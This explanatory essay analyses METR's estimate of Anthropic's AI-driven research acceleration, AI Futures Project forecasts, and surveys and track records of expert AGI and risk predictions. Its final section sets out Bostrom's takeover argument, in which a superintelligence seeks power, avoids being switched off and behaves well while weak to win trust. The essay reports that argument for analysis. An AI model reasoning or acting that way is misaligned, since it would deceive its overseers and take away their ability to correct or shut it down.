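The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR's figures range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

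METR concluded that, overall, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

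Outsiders can examine the estimate of the pace much more easily than the estimate of AI's share. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It cautioned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

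Anthropic's earlier figures give the finding some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The central estimate in the document's private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was therefore, if anything, more modest than its private data, which counts against the suspicion that it exaggerated the speed-up to impress investors.

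The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

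### Why a doubled pace implies a larger gain for researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

AI capability grows through bigger training runs and better software. If each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two to four while training runs keep growing at the old rate requires three units from software, three times as much as before. If software normally contributes two units out of three, doubling the total to six requires five units from software, or two and a half times as much. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the usual software contribution.

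Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power stays on its usual path. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

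This means each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly 12-fold gain, which fits Cotra's calculation well.

If the speed-up compounds, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it really would compound depends on the parameter r.

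### How the AI Futures Project turned the assessment into a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly publishes forecasts of AI milestones. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved these forecasts sharply earlier. The group mainly forecasts when AI will reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. It also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. TED-AI is close to superintelligence but does not have to be far better than the experts.

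They start with the speed-up that comes from AI itself, which they put at 1.7. Two simple calculations from METR's figures both give about this number. The measured pace was 1.9 times the old one, and 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of 1.72. Alternatively, 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends to see when each would reach SAR.

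| Method | When it predicts SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in "research taste", with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
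| Use a small model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. The straight-line version of this method gives July or September, depending on whether it accounts for uncertainty in its inputs. It assumes no further speedup from automation, so the early date comes entirely from the recent rise in the pace of progress.

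The method based on ECI points gives two dates, one using the staff's reports and one without them. If the reports are accurate, the forecast date for SAR is December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since then, the trend is steeper and the forecast date is July.

The last method in the table uses the project's main computer model. The model draws a value for each uncertain input, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves, simulates a future from those values, and repeats this many times. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those, SAR arrives by February 2027.

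This date is earlier than those from the simple extrapolations for two reasons. In the futures that pass the filter, AI usually already has better research taste (in the median case, it matched a median human researcher by September 2026), and further automation keeps speeding up the work. Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only futures in which the speed-up was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. This moved the predictions later, because in most of the futures selected using the November figure alone, the speed-up was growing even faster than that.

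Considering all of this, the authors all expected SAR in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown should give lower probabilities for these dates.

The observation was very surprising given their earlier assumptions. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was below 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's. Others outside the project had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

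A surprise of this size can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose someone begins with a 4 percent credence that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would report such a figure 80 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. After seeing the report, that person's credence should be:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

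If METR would make that mistake only 1 percent of the time, the answer rises to about 77 percent. Filtering the simulations skips this step because it treats the 1.7 as known. The February 2027 forecast therefore assumes that the estimate is right.

Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been at fault, but they could not reach strong conclusions about which parameters and assumptions were responsible. This is a reason to rely less on the filtered simulations, because the same model generates everything in them after November 2026. The simpler extrapolations avoid some of this problem, and most of them still end in 2027.

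### AI 2027 and the revisions that followed

The project's best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and leads either to a race or to a slowdown. Readers often took its title as a prediction of the date. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecast with a long tail of late dates can have a median later than its most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning they thought events would probably move more slowly.

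The forecasters first moved their dates later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. A company reaches this milestone, which is easier than SAR and comes before it, when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that his median had moved earlier, to mid-2028. In August he gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. The November forecast brought SAR forward to 2027.

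The comparison between the scenario and reality changed just as much. In the summer of 2026, the project judged that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and that AI's contribution to research speed was especially far behind. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's figures were right. Either the effect grew very quickly in those three months or at least one of the estimates was poor. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the new estimate relies on Anthropic's internal data.

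The revisions in both directions show that the authors respond to evidence, but it takes little evidence to move these dates by a year or more. Most of the November change came from a single assessment of one company.

### Objections to the inference

The most developed criticism comes from Karthik Tadepalli, who first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer and then changed position. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) begins its case against the new forecasts with the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute.

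Anthropic had a good reason to increase its experimental compute. If AI lets researchers produce and test more ideas, the company gains more from each additional chip it gives them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute rise by the same factor, compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent would leave about 44 percent for the extra labour that AI provides. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half.

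AI may still have caused the increase in experimental compute, if the company bought or moved the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. That would be consistent with METR's view of the cause, but it would not fully justify the extrapolation. A company has a limited number of chips to move into research, so growth from moving them may be hard to repeat each year.

The staff's reports of a 12-fold gain are even weaker evidence. According to Tadepalli, they came from informal polls in which employees answered with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had cited research showing that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

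Tadepalli also tests whether large gains are believable by asking what a company would give up to keep them. In Greenblatt's model, making every researcher seven times as fast multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and losing 91 percent of research compute would cancel that gain. So if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing either 91 percent of its experimental compute or 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

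OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the best current AI rather than GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30 percent of compute or 40 percent of headcount. Under the same assumptions, these answers imply that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12 percent. The comparison probably understates AI's whole effect, since GPT-5.2 is itself useful, and OpenAI may gain less from AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is higher, but not by much. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is large enough that forecasts based on reported productivity deserve little weight.

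This also makes the agreement among the AI Futures Project's methods weaker evidence than it appears. Several of them use Anthropic's data, and two use the staff's self-reports, so an error in those data could shift several of the forecast dates in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too optimistic. But their extrapolation of research taste doesn't use the self-reports, and it gives an earlier date than the method that relies on them most.

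Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up with competitors that seemed well ahead six months earlier, and its figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that AI assistance does not yet decide which company leads. But a company could catch up for other reasons, such as more computing power, even while research was speeding up everywhere. The lower estimate of 1.4 across all developers is a more direct reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

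The step from SAR to TED-AI poses a harder problem. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and asked how much AI helps with AI research. Those who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but they think progress will then slow in other fields because AI will lack data from them or because success there is hard to define. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence does not bear on this disagreement. In METR's newer tests, models did badly at designing evaluations and judging arguments, which makes the worry about hard-to-define success more concrete.

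Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, instead expects a company with SAR to use it to build much more general AI soon afterwards. This disagreement has a large effect on forecasts of TED-AI before 2028. Someone who gives SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving early enough, and an 80 percent chance of leading to TED-AI by then if it does, gets 48 percent. Lowering the second probability to 30 percent gives 18 percent.

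Finally, all these forecasts extend a trend far beyond its measured range. Suppose AI now doubles researchers' speed, and they could hand over all their work to it once the speedup reached 20-fold. The speed AI adds would have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. If it doubles every three months, the handover is 13 months away; at five months per doubling it is 21 months away, and at eight months almost three years. Informed people could defend any of these rates, and the trend might also change before the speedup reached 20-fold.

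Mowshowitz makes a similar point about exponential trends. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below half, but would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. This is a more reasonable reading of METR's evidence than treating 2027 as the expected date. The assessment makes a very early arrival much more believable than it was in the summer, but most of its support comes from one company's data, only part of which is public.

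## Surveys of experts and forecasters, and how accurate they have been

The forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 come from a few people who relied heavily on one company's data. Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom expect human-level AI decades later. Survey results also differ, partly because of who was surveyed and partly because of what they were asked.

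### Dates for human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom polled about 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for one of the first such surveys, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that, and gave about a one-in-three chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Many of them had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they probably took the subject more seriously than most researchers did at the time.

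In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (Grace et al., 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Their combined forecast, which assumed that science continues undisrupted, gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people in every possible task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50 percent date at 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may explain much of the change.

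The survey also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the 50 percent date for that was 2116. This is hard to reconcile with the 2047 date for tasks, because a job consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better than people could also do every job. Respondents may have thought of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, and doubted that anyone would hand them to a machine, although the question was only about what machines could do. Depending on which date they saw, readers would think AI researchers expected full automation within a generation or in the next century.

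The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement. If three researchers give a 50% chance by 2032, 2045 and 2150 respectively, the median date is 2045 but the mean is 2076.

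The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 wave, which used a demanding definition of AGI. Under that definition, the system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.

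The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050, and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If one treats the medians as a single person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only in about 2058.

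People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in that field, answered a survey on AGI timelines. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, and respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted the technology. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The middle half of the dates given for a 50 percent chance fell between 2031 and 2036.

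The definitions do not easily explain the gap between 2033 and the panel's date. The summit's definition includes physical work, which several respondents said had pushed their dates later. The panel's definition leaves out physical work but requires a product at a limited price and the agreement of most panelists. Most of the difference probably comes from who was asked, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers.

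None of these dates is for superintelligence. The panel's closest question was about the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave an 11 percent chance that AI would reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5 percent. A superintelligence that decided humanity's future would surely count as level 10. Other transformations might count too, so 11 percent is a rough upper limit on how likely the experts thought that outcome was by 2040.

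### The chance of disaster

The surveys vary even more in what they count as a disaster.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (no time limit) | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, before 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
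| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Not everyone answered both questions, so each person's answers may have been consistent. But mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine and doubled the median.

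The choice between mean and median also affects the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent for the first question, from 1,321 answers. The mean is more than three times as high because a minority gave very high probabilities. The median describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust and so gives every answer equal weight.

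According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question behind that figure also covered disempowerment, which many people think is more likely than extinction. One of the AI safety leaders put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance, though it would not necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences kept a major influence over it, so two people who expected the same future could give very different answers.

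The panel's question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covers only deaths, so a peaceful takeover by machines would not count, but a disaster that killed a billion people would, even if humanity later recovered completely.

The panel's experts thought catastrophe was more likely if AI progressed faster. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent in the slow scenario and 1 percent in the rapid one. These probabilities rose to 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and to 2 and 10 percent by 2100. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt.

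These figures don't separate the speed of progress from the power of the technology, since the rapid world has far more capable AI in 2030. But the slow world has another 70 years to catch up by 2100, and the experts still gave it only a fifth of the rapid world's risk. Either they doubted it would catch up, or they thought powerful AI would be safer if it arrived later. If they doubted it would catch up, their estimates would not be evidence about whether speed itself is dangerous.

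The experts also put the risk from all causes at 15 percent by 2100 in the rapid scenario, which leaves about 5 points for catastrophes unrelated to AI. In the slow scenario, they attributed roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI. If that share is 2 points, the total is a little under 7, and other causes again account for about 5. The comparison is rough because medians do not subtract exactly, but it gives no sign that the experts expected powerful AI to protect people from other disasters, as Bostrom hopes a superintelligence would.

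The probabilities were much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential threats were not their main concern, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain. In a newer survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing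 or stopping the development of frontier AI. That doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since even a small chance of one could justify a slowdown.

### Who replies, and a forecast that needed correcting

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. If those who ignored the invitation were less worried, the results would exaggerate the concern in the field. For example, if the mean answer to the extinction question was 16.2 percent among those who replied and would have been 5 percent among the rest, the mean for everyone would be:

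0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 5 = 6.7 percent

Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This makes bias from differences they could observe, such as where people worked, less likely, but response rates could still have varied with how worried people were. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent, so its larger sample does not make it more representative.

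Self-selection can have a much stronger effect when the invitation is open. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event about this risk. Before the event, the mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was already 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are unusually likely to be worried about it. Slight changes in the wording, the use of ranges instead of written numbers, and two years of progress in AI may also have affected the answers.

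The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of LEAP's results. Its first report described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert thought 23 percent would choose the rapid one. After critics pointed out the mistake, the Institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

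The two can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks that 60 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and that 20 percent would choose it otherwise, because people would disagree about how to describe events. If p is this expert's probability of rapid progress, the expected share is:

0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23

This gives p = 0.075, or 7.5 percent. If an expert thought the panelists would all agree on the right scenario, the same answer would mean 23 percent. The later AGI question avoids most of this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half the panelists will agree. The answer is still a forecast of the panel's vote rather than of AGI itself.

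### How the forecasts have turned out

Forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored yet, but many shorter-term ones can. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk in 2022, and 38 of its questions have since resolved. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Language models did significantly better than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

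The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
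| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
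| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, but they were higher than most panelists', so the typical panelist missed by more. Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd also mistakenly thought of gains in benchmark scores in percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is better thought of as a doubling, so a comparable rise from 10 percent would be to 20 percent, not 12.

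Todd's forecast that frontier AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Another group of forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent and the result was 72.6. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025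 than Todd expected for the end of 2026, so the information needed for a better forecast than his was probably available.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

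Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The researchers may have thought 2026 possible even though their median was 2054. Forecasts from LEAP's experts allow a rough test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. If the chance were the same every year, 81 percent over 15 years would be about 10 percent a year, and 30 percent would be a little over 2. A solution in 2026 was unlikely on either view, but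 more than four times as likely on the optimists'. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now consider the optimists' view about four times as credible as the other.

The errors were not independent, either. Surveying more researchers helps when they make separate mistakes, because many of those cancel out, but it doesn't correct an error they share, such as one that comes from all relying on the same experience of slow progress in mathematics.

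### Whether superintelligence and its dangers are also closer than forecasters think

The forecasting record is a good reason to move expected dates for human-level AI earlier, but a poor guide to how much earlier. After Todd's forecast, AI systems nearly reached the FrontierMath score expected in 2030 in about a fifth of the expected time. If the panel's expected 24-year wait for AGI, from 2026 to 2050, also shrank to a fifth, AGI would arrive in about 2031.

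Forecasters have been more wrong about some things than others, but that calculation assumes their errors are uniform. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where success is easiest to check and therefore easiest to train for. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure only about five months early, and the forecasts for GDP and employment were about right. To meet the panel's definition of AGI, a system must perform nearly all the non-physical tasks in every office job, including many that no computer can check. The panel's date for AGI should probably move by several years or more, but the FrontierMath error is too narrow a basis for moving it by nearly twenty.

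The panel's time-horizon forecasts are easier to test. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In May METR reported an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which is less than one and a half doublings from 8 hours. If that horizon doubles every four to six months, as METR's 50 percent horizon has, it will reach 8 hours between late October 2026 and January 2027. The experts must have expected a sharp slowdown or given little thought to the trend.

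Superforecasters appear to have learned more than experts from being wrong. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast for AI's effect on society by 2040 rose by 0.39 levels on Silver's scale, while the experts' average rose by 0.20. The dates they forecast are now slightly earlier than the experts'. All these answers came before the Navier–Stokes result and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the panel's forecast of 2050 is already somewhat outdated.

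For the dangers, the inference has an extra step. By the panel's own figures, rapid progress means more risk. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress 80 percent should put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent increases the overall risk by two-thirds, to 6 percent. If their other beliefs were right, forecasters who underestimated progress therefore probably underestimated the danger too. But this increase is much smaller than the fivefold difference in risk between the scenarios.

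The benchmark record does not test those other beliefs, particularly how dangerous a highly capable AI would be. Informed people disagree enormously about that danger. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90 percent of answers about human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Expecting AI ten years sooner would not be enough to move someone from the lower figure to the higher one. Among the AI safety leaders, too, those who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only 0.25, so differences in dates explained about 6 percent of the variation in risk estimates.

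### What prominent individuals expected in autumn 2026

Several people who know frontier AI well gave unusually strong warnings that September. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days earlier that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes.

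The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A "meaningful risk" could be anything from a few percent upwards, but others gave numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a similar figure from a safety researcher at Anthropic, but for the next ten years alone.

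The last estimate is far above the panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave only a 5 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Company researchers may know something the panel does not, since they work with unreleased models. But they chose to work on AI safety mostly because they already thought the danger was serious, and journalists report the most alarming statements. Their warnings are evidence that people inside the companies hold these views sincerely enough to criticise their employers, but not of how common the views are there.

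The results in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast assumes that progress in mathematics will carry over to fields where success is harder to check. The same assumption is the weak point in the forecasts for 2027.

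Ege Erdil, who in work with Besiroglu on explosive growth expects much of the delay to come from the physical economy, still thinks the wait will be longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That probability is high for someone who had earlier found an intelligence explosion implausible, and it means Erdil and Patel disagree less about the next few years than their main dates suggest.

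Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast now looks mistaken, but it concerned mathematics. A sceptic who expects AI to keep struggling with judgement, unfamiliar situations or physical work could have been wrong about the Millennium Prize problems and still be right that superintelligence is decades away. To make that position as testable as Schmidt's forecast was, the sceptic would need to name tasks that AI will still be unable to do by a given date.

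## Whether superintelligent machines would control humanity's future

If superintelligence arrives, whether in 2028 or 2080, people or machines will have to decide what happens next. One or more machines might seize power. People might hand over one function after another to machines until they no longer control anything important. A few people might rule everyone else through machines that obey them. Or people in general might stay in charge and use superintelligence as a powerful tool.

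One outcome can also lead to another. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with machines might later lose control of the machines, and would then have nobody else to call on.

### Seizure of power

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He gives two reasons why it might use that lead against people. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not care about people. The second is that most goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and with nobody able to switch the machine off. The machine would therefore have a reason to seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake. It might also behave well while it was weak, to gain people's trust.

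The size of the lead in capability depends on how fast AI improves. If capability grows a thousandfold in a year, a developer three months ahead has systems more than five times as capable as its nearest rival's. If the same growth takes ten years, its systems are only about 19 percent more capable. Someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion should therefore also doubt that a single system will dominate the world.

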